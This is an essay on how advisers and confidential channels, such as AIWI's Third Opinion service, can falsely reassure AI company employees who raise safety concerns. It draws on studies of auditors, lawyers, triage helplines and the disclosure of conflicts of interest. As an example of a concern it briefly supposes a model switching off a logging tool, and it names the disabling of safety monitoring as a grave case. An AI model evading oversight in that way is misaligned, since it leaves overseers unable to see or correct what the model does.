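Auditors are a well-studied example, because the companies whose accounts they check also hire them. In *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) gave 139 auditors from a large American accounting firm five invented cases to which accounting rules had no clear answer. Half the auditors read that the company had hired them, and they approved its accounting 29% of the time. The other half read that an outside investor had hired them, and they approved it 21%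 of the time.

The difference is modest and only just statistically significant. But no auditor had a real client or fee to lose, and the consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias", which should have made them wary of bias. Neither age nor experience affected their answers.

Paying advisers a fixed fee may not remove the bias. In another experiment by Moore and colleagues, 112 members of the public played buyers and sellers of a company, or the agents advising them. Each agent gave the researchers a private valuation and earned a bonus if it was close to the value chosen by a panel of experts, which was $14 million. Sellers' agents valued the company at $17.6 million on average and buyers' agents at $9.8 million. The bias did not differ significantly between agents on a fixed fee and those who gained from a better price, but with only 56 agents the study could easily have missed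 an effect.

The agents also underestimated their own bias. Buyers' agents thought their role had lowered their valuations by $0.13 million, but their valuations were $4.2 million below the experts'. Some of that gap may reflect inexperience, since amateurs with no client might also have disagreed with the experts. Still, an adviser on a company's payroll may sincerely believe a reassuring answer the company would like to hear. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) call this process "moral seduction" in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, and write that professionals often don't notice how far a conflict of interest has compromised them.

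Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. In a field study, *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) compared audits with independent measurements at the same plants and found that 29% of audits falsely reported a reading within the legal limit. The auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particulates, but Duflo and colleagues put the true figure at 59%.

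The researchers then changed the system for half of 473 plants. They assigned auditors at random, paid them a flat fee from a central fund and had engineers repeat a fifth of the readings without warning. In the second year, they also tied the auditors' pay to accuracy. False reports of compliance fell by 80%. Auditors who worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come only from replacing bad auditors with better ones.

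Duflo and colleagues introduced these changes as a package, so the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. Many of the original errors were also probably deliberate. An audit often cost less than taking the readings would have, which suggests that some auditors never took them. An adviser on AI safety has no readings to invent, but a judgement about risk is harder to check than a measurement of smoke.

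### Lawyers who represent the company

Company lawyers are paid by the company and also have a formal duty to it. AIWI quotes a warning from the National Whistleblower Center, an American advocacy group, that they must act in the "best interest of the company, not the whistleblower". This duty doesn't always favour reassurance, because a company may be much better off learning about a problem early. But it may lead a lawyer to ask whether the company has broken the law, and an AI system can be dangerous even if no one has broken the law.

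People also quickly come to believe the side they represent. Spamann (2020), in *Extension*, assigned law students at random to one side of a classroom argument. Within 40 minutes, their predictions of the outcome substantially favoured that side, even when they were reminded that predicting requires more neutrality than advocating. Eigen and Listokin (2012), in *Do Lawyers Really Believe Their Own Hype, and Should They?*, found the same bias in students who had argued mock cases in competitions. These students were arguing a case, whereas a lawyer who answers a worried employee may try to be neutral, but may also have spent years representing the company.

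### Limits on referrals

Some advisers have to ration hospital beds or investigators' time. A limit on referrals has the same effect as a higher threshold for referral. In the example of 200 concerns, an adviser who could have caught 9 of the 10 valid ones would catch only about 6 if investigators could take just 25 cases.

NHS 111 has to balance limiting referrals against catching serious cases. Its clinicians miss a larger share of serious cases than its call handlers do. Pressure to limit referrals may explain the difference, but this can't be determined from its records, because the clinicians also have different training and speak to callers at a later stage.

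### Upsetting the asker or accusing a colleague

An adviser who tells an employee that a concern is serious may be telling them to risk their job, and may also be accusing someone the adviser knows. The Dutch cancer specialists who kept quiet about minor disagreements to protect their relationships with referring doctors faced similar pressure, although those disagreements may not have mattered to the patients.

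Moore and colleagues point out that auditors know their clients personally but not the investors who rely on the audit. An adviser inside an AI company may likewise know the engineer whose work is in question but not the people a failure would hurt.

A third experiment with buyers and sellers tested the effect of personal contact. Agents who had never met their clients gave private valuations that leaned $1.4 million towards the client's interest, compared with $3.5 million for agents who had met them, though the difference could be due to chance. Spending a few minutes getting to know the client had no clear effect beyond that of sitting next to them, but this is much less contact than years of working together.

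### Mistakes that nobody reports back

Advisers can correct a bad threshold only if they hear about both kinds of mistake. The adviser in the example of 200 concerns gives 19 false alarms and 4 false reassurances. Suppose half of the people who acted on a false alarm come back to say the investigation found nothing, and none of the falsely reassured people return. The adviser hears about nine or ten false alarms and no false reassurances. The adviser would naturally conclude that they should warn fewer people, which would make the channel miss even more valid concerns.

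Burden learned about the false reassurance in the appendix case only because the patient's pain continued and the psychiatrists asked for help again. An AI company employee who is falsely reassured may see no comparable sign that something is still wrong, and so may not ask again.

Advisers can't rely on confidence in place of feedback. In the third experiment by Moore and colleagues, 57% of agents bet that their valuation was within $1.5 million of the experts', but only 25% of the valuations were. Agents' bets were not significantly more successful than guessing. An adviser who feels sure that a concern is minor may therefore have little reason to be sure, especially if nobody has ever told them about a serious concern they missed.

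### Pressure towards alarm

Fear of blame pulls advisers towards alarm. If an adviser reassures someone who then dies, a lawsuit or a newspaper story may follow, whereas the burden of an unnecessary referral falls mostly on other people. Advisers can therefore protect themselves by referring anyone whose case is even slightly doubtful. This could explain why NHS 111's call handlers are cautious, but their caution could also be a sensible response to having no medical training.

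A defensive referral can also leave the original question unanswered. AIWI recommends that employees consult an independent lawyer before escalating a high-stakes concern. This is reasonable for someone who could lose their job, but a lawyer may not be able to tell them whether the AI system is dangerous.

Blame can only counteract the pull towards reassurance if people discover the misses. If a missed AI risk takes years to cause harm, everyone may have forgotten who gave the advice. Moore and colleagues make a similar argument about auditors, who face the client's displeasure immediately but legal penalties only later, if at all. Fear of blame is therefore probably a weaker safeguard against false reassurance at AI companies than in medicine, where misses often come to light sooner.

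An adviser's employer can also want alarming answers. In *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to assess the same offenders' files. The researchers led some to believe they were working for the prosecution and others for the defence. The prosecution group tended to rate the offenders as more dangerous than the defence group did, by up to 0.85 standard deviations, which is more than half the gap between valid and invalid concerns in the example of 200 askers.

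Even seeing their own scores did not convince these experts that they were biased. According to Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court*, each group thought a different group was most at risk of bias, with public employees suspecting private practitioners and older experts suspecting younger ones.

Lawyers for whistleblowers may have a financial reason to encourage a report. Some American programmes pay informants a share of the penalties their information leads to, and a lawyer may take part of this award instead of charging a fee. Hope of future work can also lead an adviser to strengthen a client's case. In the second experiment by Moore and colleagues, agents on a fixed fee endorsed the client's valuation unchanged 50% of the time. Agents whose clients could reward them with more business did so only 17% of the time, and two-thirds of the changes they suggested moved the price further in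 the client's favour.

But a lawyer who depends on awards earns nothing from a report that leads to no penalty, so they have good reason to turn away weak cases and also reports of serious AI risks that break no law. An employee who hears "you don't have a case" might wrongly conclude that there is no danger. This fee arrangement can therefore encourage lawyers to raise alarm about profitable concerns, while leaving employees falsely reassured about the rest.

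Campaign groups can gain publicity and support for new laws from a dramatic disclosure. AIWI advises insiders while campaigning for AI companies to publish their whistleblowing policies, and its leaders have a background in AI safety. It also has reasons to be careful, because a baseless disclosure could damage its reputation and its working relationship with companies such as OpenAI, with which it has discussed its criticisms. It is unknown whether any of this affects the advice insiders receive.

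### Why disclosing a conflict can make advice worse

The usual response to a conflict of interest is to disclose it, so that people can treat the advice with more caution. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore tested this idea in two experiments, which *The Dirt on Coming Clean* describes in full. In the first, 147 students played either advisers, who could examine jars of coins closely, or estimators, who saw each jar for about ten seconds from a distance. Estimators earned more for accurate guesses. Some advisers also earned more when the estimator was accurate, but others earned more when the estimator guessed too high.

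The jars contained $18.16 on average. Advisers who shared the estimator's interest suggested $16.48, and those with a hidden conflict of interest suggested $20.16. When a note in large type disclosed the conflict to the estimator, the average suggestion rose to $24.16.

In the second experiment, 261 people did a similar task with the sale prices of local houses. Advisers knew the tax valuation and recent sales nearby, and each pair worked together for four rounds, so the estimator could learn how far to trust the adviser.

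| | Coins | Houses |
|---|---|---|
| Exaggeration when the conflict was hidden | $3.32 | $31,351 |
| Exaggeration when the adviser's conflict was disclosed | $7.10 | $51,562 |
| Estimator's earnings per round when it was hidden | $1.59 | $1.37 |
| Estimator's earnings per round when it was disclosed | $1.25 | $0.87 |

Exaggeration here means the difference between what advisers suggested and what they privately believed. When the conflict was disclosed, people estimating house prices discounted the advice by about $14,000 more than when the conflict was hidden, but the advice had risen by about $19,000. The drop in earnings was statistically significant for houses and just short of significance for coins.

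Cain suggests two reasons why advisers exaggerated more. They may have expected the estimator to discount their advice and raised it to compensate. They may also have felt less guilty about misleading someone who had been warned, which psychologists call *moral licensing*. A meta-analysis of 115 experiments, *Observation moderates the moral licensing effect* (2025), found evidence for licensing when other people were watching but evidence against it when nobody was. Participants in the coin and house experiments were anonymous to one another, so compensation may explain more of the effect than reduced guilt does.

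Cain, Loewenstein and Moore published the house experiment in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011), and Sunita Sah repeated it in 2019. Advisers again gave more biased advice after disclosure. There was little or no sign that estimates were higher or less accurate, but the two studies together still showed that disclosure left estimators worse off financially.

Other experiments had different results. In *Disclosing advisor's interests neither hurts nor helps*, Ismayilov and Potters (2013) found that deceptive advice was equally common with and without disclosure, and that advisers did not consider deception more acceptable after a warning. In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy agree that mandatory disclosure can make advice worse, but suggest that it may be unnecessary where advisers compete for clients.

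Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, try to explain why disclosure improved advice in some studies. Advisers in those experiments often knew that the right answer lay within a narrow range, so any answer outside it was plainly a lie. In one experiment, estimators could also impose an automatic penalty. They argue that disclosure works well under these conditions, but that real advisers can usually claim a bad answer was an honest judgement. Cain has an interest in defending the original experiments, but the argument still seems right for questions about AI safety, where an adviser could defend almost any answer short of an extreme one.

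Disclosing a conflict of interest can also put pressure on the person receiving the advice. *The paradox of disclosure* (Sah, 2023) describes an experiment in which people chose between two lotteries, one worth more than twice as much as the other. Advisers earned a reward if the person picked the worse one. People trusted the advice less when the adviser disclosed this reward, but 81% followed the bad advice, compared with 52% when the adviser hid the reward. Those who knew about the reward felt uncomfortable depriving the adviser of it.

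In a follow-up experiment, 84% of participants followed the advice when the adviser disclosed the conflict of interest in person, but only 52% did when a third party disclosed it. An employee might therefore find it easier to question a company helpline's reassurance if someone outside the helpline had told them that the company pays the helpline's staff.

Disclosing a possible bias sometimes makes an adviser more persuasive, because it also advertises their expertise. Sah and colleagues showed about 450 men a video in which a surgeon explained two treatments for prostate cancer. Among those who heard the surgeon admit to a bias towards surgery, 74% chose surgery, compared with 65% of the others. Likewise, an expert who says "I used to work at that company" might seem better informed about it rather than more likely to favour it.

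In all these experiments, the advisers wanted to influence a guess or a choice between options. A company that wants its staff to drop a concern has an easier task, because doing nothing takes no effort and carries no immediate risk. Disclosure might protect those staff even less, but the experiments did not test this.

### Whether independence solves the problem

An outside expert with no employer to protect can still be biased, even without being paid to be. Sah cites a survey in which 79% of surgeons would choose surgery for their own early prostate cancer and 92% of radiation specialists would choose radiation, although the two treatments have similar five-year results. AI experts may also favour the approach they trained in. If they share a professional community or a funder with the company's researchers, they may accept the same assumptions or hesitate to criticise people whose help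 they could need later.

Shared background also brings useful knowledge. *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (Li, 2017) studied reviewers who decided which medical research the US National Institutes of Health should fund. Those who worked close to an applicant's field were more biased in its favour but also better at recognising good projects. Excluding them would have lowered the average quality of funded projects by about 3%, according to the American Economic Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017).

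That is a small benefit, and Li measured quality by later citations, which may be biased towards well-connected fields. Reviewers also don't always favour work close to their own. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* (2016) cites a blinded review in which reviewers judged applications closer to their own expertise more harshly. So an expert from the same community as a company's researchers may be more lenient or more critical than a stranger.

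The grant reviewers could all read the full application. Outside advisers on AI are often at a much greater disadvantage because they can't see the documents behind a concern. In Burden's study of informal medical consultations, a full review led to major changes only for patients whose doctors had passed on faulty information.

An internal adviser can often find the missing facts. If an engineer reports that a model switched off a logging tool, the adviser may be able to search the records for other cases and ask who approved the test. The adviser may also know whether colleagues have raised the same concern. If the concern is valid, an internal adviser can take it to someone who can delay a release, while an outside adviser can only tell the engineer what to do next.

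The example of 200 concerns gives a rough idea of how much bias this knowledge could outweigh. Suppose the internal adviser has the full facts and the outsider has half the ability to tell valid concerns from invalid ones. The outsider has no reason to favour the company and sets a cautious threshold, while the internal adviser is more reluctant to raise the alarm. A miss is again 50 times as bad as a false alarm:

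| Adviser | Valid concerns caught | False alarms | Total cost, in false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider with half the ability | 9 of 10 | 132 | 182 |
| Internal adviser, mildly biased | 7 of 10 | 30 | 180 |
| Internal adviser, more biased | 6 of 10 | 19 | 219 |

The mildly biased insider does about as much good as the neutral outsider, despite missing three times as many valid concerns. With slightly more bias, the insider becomes clearly worse. The result also depends on the outsider's willingness to raise so many false alarms. An outsider who treats missing information as a reason to reassure would lose the advantage of independence.

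These figures assume that the company acts on a warning from either adviser. If managers listen only to their own staff, the case for the insider is stronger. But an insider who answers to the managers responsible for the problem may never pass the warning on.

An adviser can be both independent and well informed. The auditors in Gujarat could enter the plants and take their own measurements even when the plants didn't choose or pay them. An outside adviser on AI could do something similar if a company or a regulator gave them access to the company's records, but an individual employee usually can't give them that access.

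## What do people do after being told not to worry, and can the answer be made safer?

People don't always follow the advice they get. Lewis, Stone and colleagues (2021), in *Patient compliance with NHS 111 advice*, linked 3.6 million calls by adults in Yorkshire and the Humber to hospital records. Of the callers told to go to an emergency department, 69% went within 48 hours. Of those directed to self-care or to services such as general practice, 10.5% went to an emergency department anyway, and hospitals admitted 37% of these. *Compliance with telephone triage advice among adults aged 45 years and older* reports similar results for an Australian helpline. Of the callers advised to seek emergency care, 69% did so, and of those told their problem was not urgent, 7% still went to hospital within a day.

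The English figure of 10.5% combines two different groups. Only 8.5% of callers directed to services such as general practice went to an emergency department, compared with 18.2% of the self-care group, which also includes people who hung up before hearing any advice. A visit alone doesn't show that the advice was wrong. About 12% of the visits were non-urgent, and hospitals admitted only 3.8% of all callers in the two groups.

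The share of AI company employees who pursue a concern after reassurance could be lower, since they have no worsening symptoms to prompt them.

### Delay after an all-clear

*Over-reassurance and undersupport after a 'false alarm'* (Renzi, Whitaker and Wardle, 2015) reviewed 19 studies of people who had seen a doctor about possible cancer symptoms and been given the all-clear. Some patients later blamed new symptoms on the earlier, harmless diagnosis. One bowel cancer patient, whose colonoscopy had found nothing, "did nothing for about two years" about continued bleeding. Others felt dismissed by the doctor and were afraid of looking like hypochondriacs if they went back, so a dismissive answer can keep people away even if it doesn't convince them.

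One of the studies compared how long it took 242 bowel cancer patients to get a diagnosis:

| At the first visit, the doctor | Months to diagnosis | Months for other patients |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosed something other than cancer | 10.2 | 2.4 |
| Said not to worry, or to keep monitoring the symptoms | 6.8 | 4.4 |
| Did not explain the next steps | 8.2 | 3.4 |

These gaps probably overstate the effect of reassurance. Vague symptoms make doctors more likely to reassure patients and also make cancer harder to diagnose. Doctors caused some of the delays themselves. Most of the 19 studies were small and asked cancer patients to explain past delays, and patients may give explanations that ease their guilt.

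Some patients also came back quickly. In another of the studies, doctors had at first given the all-clear to 155 people with head or neck cancer. Half of them returned within three weeks, and 90% within four months.

Research on screening has found even less. Petticrew, Sowden and colleagues (2000) went through 6,660 abstracts for *False-negative results in screening programmes* and found only one study that directly measured the psychological effects of a false negative. In English breast screening, 90% of women who had attended before came when invited again, compared with 75% of women invited for the first time. Most of the returning women had received a negative result, so it evidently hadn't made them complacent about screening. But they had already shown they were willing to attend, and going to a routine appointment is different from reporting a new lump.

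People may also misjudge how reassurance would affect them. In *Understanding of a negative bowel screening result and potential impact*, focus group members thought a negative result might delay a visit to the doctor for a while, though more for others than for themselves. They did not expect it to stop them from going if symptoms persisted. For *The contribution of a negative colorectal screening test result to symptom appraisal*, Barnett, Weller and colleagues (2018) interviewed 26 people who developed bowel cancer after a negative result. These patients had taken the result as an all-clear, and only some recalled, on reflection, the warning that the test could miss cancer.

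### How far advice moves people

Experiments on advice avoid the problem of faulty memories. Participants make an estimate, hear an adviser's estimate and then revise their own. The *weight of advice* is the share of the distance they move:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate).

*A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) combined results from 17,296 people. On average, participants moved their judgements 32% of the way towards the advice when the adviser seemed poor, 37% when the adviser was described neutrally and 48% when the adviser seemed good.

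Suppose an employee thinks there is a 40% chance that a problem is serious, and an expert puts it at 2%. An employee who moves 48% of the way toward the expert's estimate will still think there is about a 22% chance that the problem is serious, but will stay silent if their threshold for reporting is 30%.

Averages can hide large differences between people. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* cites earlier research suggesting that the average weight people give to advice may come from a mixture of strategies. At the extreme, an average weight of 48% could mean that nearly half of people adopt the expert's view completely and the rest ignore it.

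Worried people may be especially easy to reassure. *Sleep Deprivation and Advice Taking* cites research in which making people anxious led them to rely more on advice. *Why Does Advice Discounting Occur?* reports that people who are confident in their own view tend to discount advice. These experiments mostly involved low-stakes numerical guesses, so they are weak evidence of what someone with a serious concern would do.

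### When a channel is better than none

To tell whether a channel helps, we need to know what askers would have done without it. Let *u* be the chance that someone with a valid concern escalates it unaided, meaning that they take it to somebody who can act on it. Let *a* be the chance that they escalate after a warning, and *r* the chance after a reassurance. A channel that catches a share *s* of valid concerns increases escalation only if *sa* + (1 − *s*)*r* is greater than *u*. If a warning makes people more likely to escalate than a reassurance does, this means that

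*s* > (*u* − *r*) / (*a* − *r*).

Suppose that 30% of people with a valid concern would escalate unaided, 70% would after a warning and 5% would after a reassurance. The channel must then catch more than 25/65, or about 38%, of valid concerns. These figures are only illustrative, and the result changes a lot when they do:

| Escalate unaided | After a warning | After reassurance | Share of valid concerns the channel must catch |
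|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 70% | 5% | 38% |
| 10% | 70% | 5% | 8% |
| 50% | 70% | 5% | 69% |
| 30% | 40% | 5% | 71% |
| 30% | 70% | 20% | 20% |

Even a poor adviser can help at a company where hardly anyone reports concerns, as long as its warnings give people the courage to report them. If people are still too afraid to act after a warning, the channel may do little except discourage some of them from reporting.

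Most medical studies don't report what callers with serious illnesses would have done without the advice line, but *Impact of a telephone triage service for non-critical emergencies in Switzerland* reports what callers in general said they would have done. Of 412 callers, 242 said they would have gone to an emergency department or walk-in clinic. Nurses suggested something else to 114 of these, and 100 followed the advice. The nurses also told 42 of the other 170 callers to seek emergency care. Combining the Swiss figure for callers who would have sought care without advice with the English figures for what people did after advice gives a break-even point of 83%. This estimate is very rough because it mixes two countries and includes people who weren't seriously ill, but it shows that a line may need to be very accurate if most callers would have sought care anyway.

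A randomised trial can more directly compare having a channel with not having one. In the chatbot trial by Bean and colleagues, the control group's odds of naming a relevant illness were 1.76 times those of people who consulted a chatbot. Current chatbots may do better, but the result shows that a knowledgeable adviser can leave people worse informed than they would have been without one.

### Counting correct reassurance

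The 38% break-even point leaves out the benefit of reassuring people whose concerns are unfounded. In the example, 190 of the 200 concerns are unfounded, and the adviser wrongly warns 19 of the people who raise them. If people with unfounded concerns escalate at the same rates as the others, they would make 57 needless escalations without the channel and about 22 with it. When a miss is 50 times as harmful as a false alarm, counting the 35 prevented escalations lowers the break-even point to about 28%.

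The benefit disappears if people with unfounded concerns would seldom escalate them without the channel. If only 10% would, there would be 19 needless escalations, slightly fewer than the 22 with the channel. The channel would then have to catch about 39% of valid concerns.

Correct reassurance can also spare people worry and needless effort or expense. *Medication-related calls received by a national telenursing triage and advice service* reports that 1,277 callers to an Australian helpline had planned to ring for an ambulance or go to an emergency department, and nurses advised none of them to do so. If the nurses were right every time, calls averaging ten minutes saved over a thousand people a needless emergency visit.

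### Saying what would overturn the answer

Advisers can make reassurance safer with little effort by *safety-netting*, which means telling people which signs would show that the answer is wrong and what to do if they appear. Neighbour, who first described it, suggested that doctors ask themselves what they expect to happen if they are right, how they will know if they are wrong, and what they would do then. An adviser might tell an engineer that a logging failure looks like a known bug, but to come back the same day if it happens again after the next update.

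Safety-netting is standard in general practice, but there is little evidence that it catches missed illnesses. *Development of a tool for coding safety-netting behaviours in primary care* explains that safety-netting is now so widely recommended that a trial withholding it from some patients might be unethical.

Burvenich, Bos and colleagues (2024) reviewed 30 studies in *Effectiveness of safety-netting approaches for acutely ill children*, but missed illness was not among their main outcomes. Written advice reduced the odds of a return visit by 26%. Fewer return visits are good if the children were getting better, but a child with a missed infection needs to return. Written advice also didn't clearly improve parents' knowledge, while spoken advice, videos and websites may have. A leaflet might therefore make people feel safer without teaching them what to look for.

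Patients and clinicians in *Safety-netting strategies for primary and emergency care*, a Swedish design project, suggested asking people to repeat the advice in their own words and making it easy for them to come back. Renzi and colleagues recommend planning a follow-up soon after the first answer. A planned follow-up would also help at an AI company, because it doesn't rely on the employee to notice a problem. A confidential channel would need a safe way to contact the employee, though.

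Safety-netting takes a few minutes and leads some people to return needlessly. Its main limitation is that the warning signs have to appear before the harm. The theft of model weights, the files that contain a trained AI system, might leave no trace that an employee would notice.

### Admitting that the facts are insufficient

An adviser who lacks the facts to judge a concern could say "I can't tell from this". Ideally, that answer would leave the asker as likely to escalate the concern as they were before asking. Burvenich and colleagues count telling parents about uncertainty as a form of safety-netting, but their comparisons don't isolate its effect.

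The NHS-Galleri trial of a blood test for cancer in England went further and gave no reassurance. Sasieni, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Multi-Cancer Early Detection Test on Late-Stage Cancer Diagnosis*, randomly assigned 142,250 people to have their blood tested or stored. Nurses contacted only those with a positive result, so people who heard nothing didn't know whether their blood had been tested.

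Not telling participants about their negative results was a sensible precaution. Neal, Dolly and colleagues (2026) found in *Performance of a multi-cancer early detection test* that 98.9% of negative results were correct, but the test caught only 31% of the cancers diagnosed within a year. A negative result lowered the average chance of cancer only from 1.5% to 1.1%. A cancer diagnosis followed 2,114 negative results, and some of those participants might have ignored their symptoms if they had been told their results.

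Testing did not reduce late-stage cancers, which was the trial's main aim, but 21% fewer people in the tested group had their cancer diagnosed through an emergency visit. Participants were not told about negative results, so the trial can't show how people would behave if they were.

Suppose the adviser in the example says "I can't tell" to three of the four people they would have falsely reassured, and to 60 of the 171 they would have correctly reassured. If these people escalate at the unaided rate of 30%, they will make on average 0.75 more valid escalations and 15 more needless ones. That is worthwhile when a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm. But an adviser could say "I can't tell" to avoid difficult judgements, and an asker might hear it as "probably fine". To prevent this, the adviser should name the missing fact and suggest who could supply it.

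### Stating what the answer assumes

An adviser can sometimes give a useful answer that depends on a particular fact. If the adviser tells an engineer that a failed safety test is acceptable only when the people who approved the release knew about it, the engineer knows to check whether they did.

This might have helped in Burden's example of the perforated appendix. If the first doctor had said that a lack of iron was the likely explanation "as long as the blood cultures are clear", the psychiatrists might have mentioned the abnormal culture. But the doctor would have had to think of infection to add that condition, and no adviser can list every assumption.

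Some patients forgot that their bowel test could miss cancer, which suggests that a general disclaimer is easy to overlook. A specific condition that must be met for the reassurance to apply should be easier to remember and act on, although Barnett and colleagues did not test one. Adding one takes the adviser little effort, but the asker may be unable to find out whether it is met, or may arouse suspicion by asking.

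### Getting two separate answers

A channel could have two advisers answer separately and reassure the asker only if both see no need to act. In the example, each adviser misses 40% of valid concerns and wrongly warns 10% of the other askers. If their errors are independent, only 16% of valid concerns (0.4 × 0.4) will get past both advisers, and 19% of the other askers will get a wrong warning from at least one. The channel will then catch about 8.4 of the 10 valid concerns and raise 36 false alarms.

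Each adviser should question the asker, to keep the advisers' errors as independent as possible. This takes more time and reveals the concern to another person. The channel could save some time by consulting the second adviser only when the first would reassure the asker.

Cervical screening is a rough precedent for having a second adviser check the answer. Petticrew and colleagues report that quickly rechecking every negative slide may find more than half of the missed abnormalities. But a second adviser may still lack the company's records, whereas the second slide reader can examine the whole slide.

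### Referring the gravest concerns automatically

A channel could also send certain types of concerns for a full review even if they sound harmless. These might include suspected theft of model weights, falsified safety results and deliberate disabling of safety monitoring. Emergency phone lines already do something similar by checking for danger signs first.

Such a list works best if the concerns on it are more likely than others to be valid. Suppose it covers 20 of the 200 concerns, and 5 of those 20 are valid. On average, the adviser would have missed 2 of the 5 and correctly reassured 13 or 14 of the other 15 people. Referring all 20 automatically would therefore catch two more valid concerns, with about 7 extra false alarms for each. If only one of the 20 were valid, there would be about 43 extra false alarms for each additional valid concern caught, which would be worthwhile only if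 these concerns were especially dangerous.

Advisers might start to treat anything not on the list as safe. Employees might also avoid a channel that could pass on their concern without their permission. An outside service could instead urge employees to seek a full review and help arrange one, but leave the decision to them.

### Whether these changes only move the threshold

One possible objection is that all these changes catch more valid concerns only by making advisers more cautious, which also produces more false alarms. If so, it would be simpler to tell advisers to lower their threshold for raising a concern.

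The example allows a comparison. For safety-netting, suppose the share of people who escalate after a reassurance rises from 5% to 20% when the concern is valid, and from 5% to 10% when it isn't. The other rows use the assumptions above, and a miss is again 50 times as harmful as a false alarm:

| Approach | Valid concerns escalated, of 10 | Unfounded concerns escalated, of 190 | Total cost, in false alarms |
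|---|---|---|---|
| No channel | 3.0 | 57 | 407 |
| One adviser, original threshold | 4.4 | 22 | 302 |
| With safety-netting | 5.0 | 30 | 280 |
| With "I can't tell" | 5.2 | 37 | 279 |
| With a list for automatic referral | 5.7 | 31 | 246 |
| With two independent advisers | 6.0 | 33 | 235 |
| One adviser, lower threshold | 6.4 | 59 | 241 |

The objection has some merit, since a lower threshold does better than most of the alternatives. But a lower threshold leads to 59 needless escalations, compared with 33 for two advisers. If a miss were only 25 times as bad as a false alarm, two advisers would be clearly better, with a weighted error total of 134 compared with 150.

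Two advisers do better than one because they combine separate judgements. A single adviser would have to raise about 56 false alarms, instead of 36, to catch the same 8.4 valid concerns. Safety-netting can also add information, because a problem that gets worse may show that the first answer was wrong. But "I can't tell" is little more than a milder warning unless it leads someone to find the missing fact.

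Some real problems will be missed whatever form the answer takes. In cervical screening, at least 5% of abnormalities seem impossible to catch without raising more false alarms, according to Petticrew and colleagues.

False alarms can also discourage people from coming back. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* cites an American analysis in which 77% of women returned for screening after a correct negative result, but 61% did after a false alarm that required early follow-up. Another study found a fall of only about 3%. An employee who risks their job over a false alarm may be much less willing to ask again.

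## How exposed are the channels open to staff at AI companies?

An AI company employee with a concern can ask a colleague, use the company's own reporting channel or consult outside experts. The Berlin non-profit OAISIS, later renamed AIWI, launched Third Opinion on 12 December 2024 to find those experts. Co-founder Karl Koch described it in OAISIS's *Third Opinion Launches To Help AI Professionals Evaluate Concerning Developments* (2024) as a way for AI staff to "clarify the facts". But the experts never see the facts of the case. They can explain which facts would make a situation worrying, and the employee has to compare that answer with what they know.

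### How Third Opinion handles a question

AIWI's *Third Opinion* describes a process in which the employee writes a question that contains no confidential information and nothing that could identify them or their employer. AIWI suggests considering whether a knowledgeable teammate who read the question could tell where it came from. It also recommends rewriting the question with a language model on a private computer to disguise the employee's writing style.

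The employee submits the question through Tor, a network that hides a user's internet address, and receives a code for logging back in. AIWI stores no e-mail addresses, so it can't notify the employee of a reply. It arranges an anonymous call, with the camera off, to refine the question and discuss which experts to approach. AIWI recruits the experts for that one question, and they must agree to keep it confidential before they see it.

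The answers can take several weeks. The employee can send follow-up questions through AIWI, then either stop or ask to be introduced to a support organisation that can hear confidential details under legal privilege. AIWI deletes the conversation after 21 days of inactivity. It does not guarantee that it will find an expert or that the expert will be right.

AIWI illustrates the process with an imaginary employee, Tom. His employer, Omega AI Labs, doesn't publish its evaluations, the tests it runs on its models. Tom suspects this is inadequate for a company of its size but wonders if he is overreacting, so he asks, "Should my lab publish their model evals?" During the call, this becomes a threshold question about what a lab should consider when deciding whether to publish, when it should publish or hold back, and what leading labs have done in public. Tom suggests two researchers, and AIWI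 adds a third. Their answers arrive over about three weeks, and Tom uses them to argue for a change of policy.

### Where Tom's concern could get lost

Tom's story ends well, but it would be much less reassuring if one of the unpublished tests had shown that the model could help someone build a biological weapon, and nobody had told the managers who approve releases. His question about publication mentions neither fact, so three competent researchers might correctly reply that labs often have good reasons to keep test results private. Tom might then drop a concern they had never heard about. Something similar happened in Denver, where a doctor asked when to repeat a chest X-ray for a patient who turned out to have sepsis.

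The threshold wording gives Tom some protection because he can recognise his own situation in a reply without having disclosed it. For example, one researcher might reply that secrecy is worrying when the tests reveal a dangerous capability. This is an advantage over asking whether a vaguely described problem is serious, but it works only if an expert thinks of the right condition and Tom knows whether it is met.

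Tom asked for help because he didn't trust his own judgement, but he still has to decide for himself whether his company has crossed the experts' threshold. If he hopes to hear that he is overreacting, he may read an ambiguous answer that way. AIWI could reduce this risk by asking each employee which of the experts' conditions their case meets. An answer such as "two of the four" would reveal very little about the company but give the experts a reason to look again.

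Some of the wording AIWI recommends could make false reassurance more likely. AIWI suggests asking what leading labs do and what would count as standard, and warns that answers about precedent will draw only on public information. A company can follow standard practice and still take a dangerous risk, especially in an industry with few settled rules. The experts also may not know what standard practice is if companies keep it secret.

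A three-week wait hardly matters for a question about publishing policy, but it could matter a lot before a release. In April 2025, anonymous insiders reported that OpenAI had cut safety evaluations of its flagship models from months to days, according to AIWI's *What Happens When AI Insiders Speak Up?*. An employee who asked Third Opinion about a flaw in such a short evaluation might get a good answer only after the model was in use. AIWI says it can try to speed up urgent cases.

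The deletion rule protects employees but makes follow-up harder. AIWI advises employees to log in every three to five days while they wait for answers. If an employee stops checking, AIWI can't tell them that an expert has answered, and an expert who later has second thoughts about a reassuring answer can't reach them unless they come back. Deletion also removes records that an auditor might want.

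AIWI's staff are better placed than any one expert to notice that several people are asking about the same problem. But they may have deleted the first question before the second arrives. Even if they remember it, it's hard to know whether both questions concern the same company, because its name and any identifying details are removed.

### What several independent experts can add

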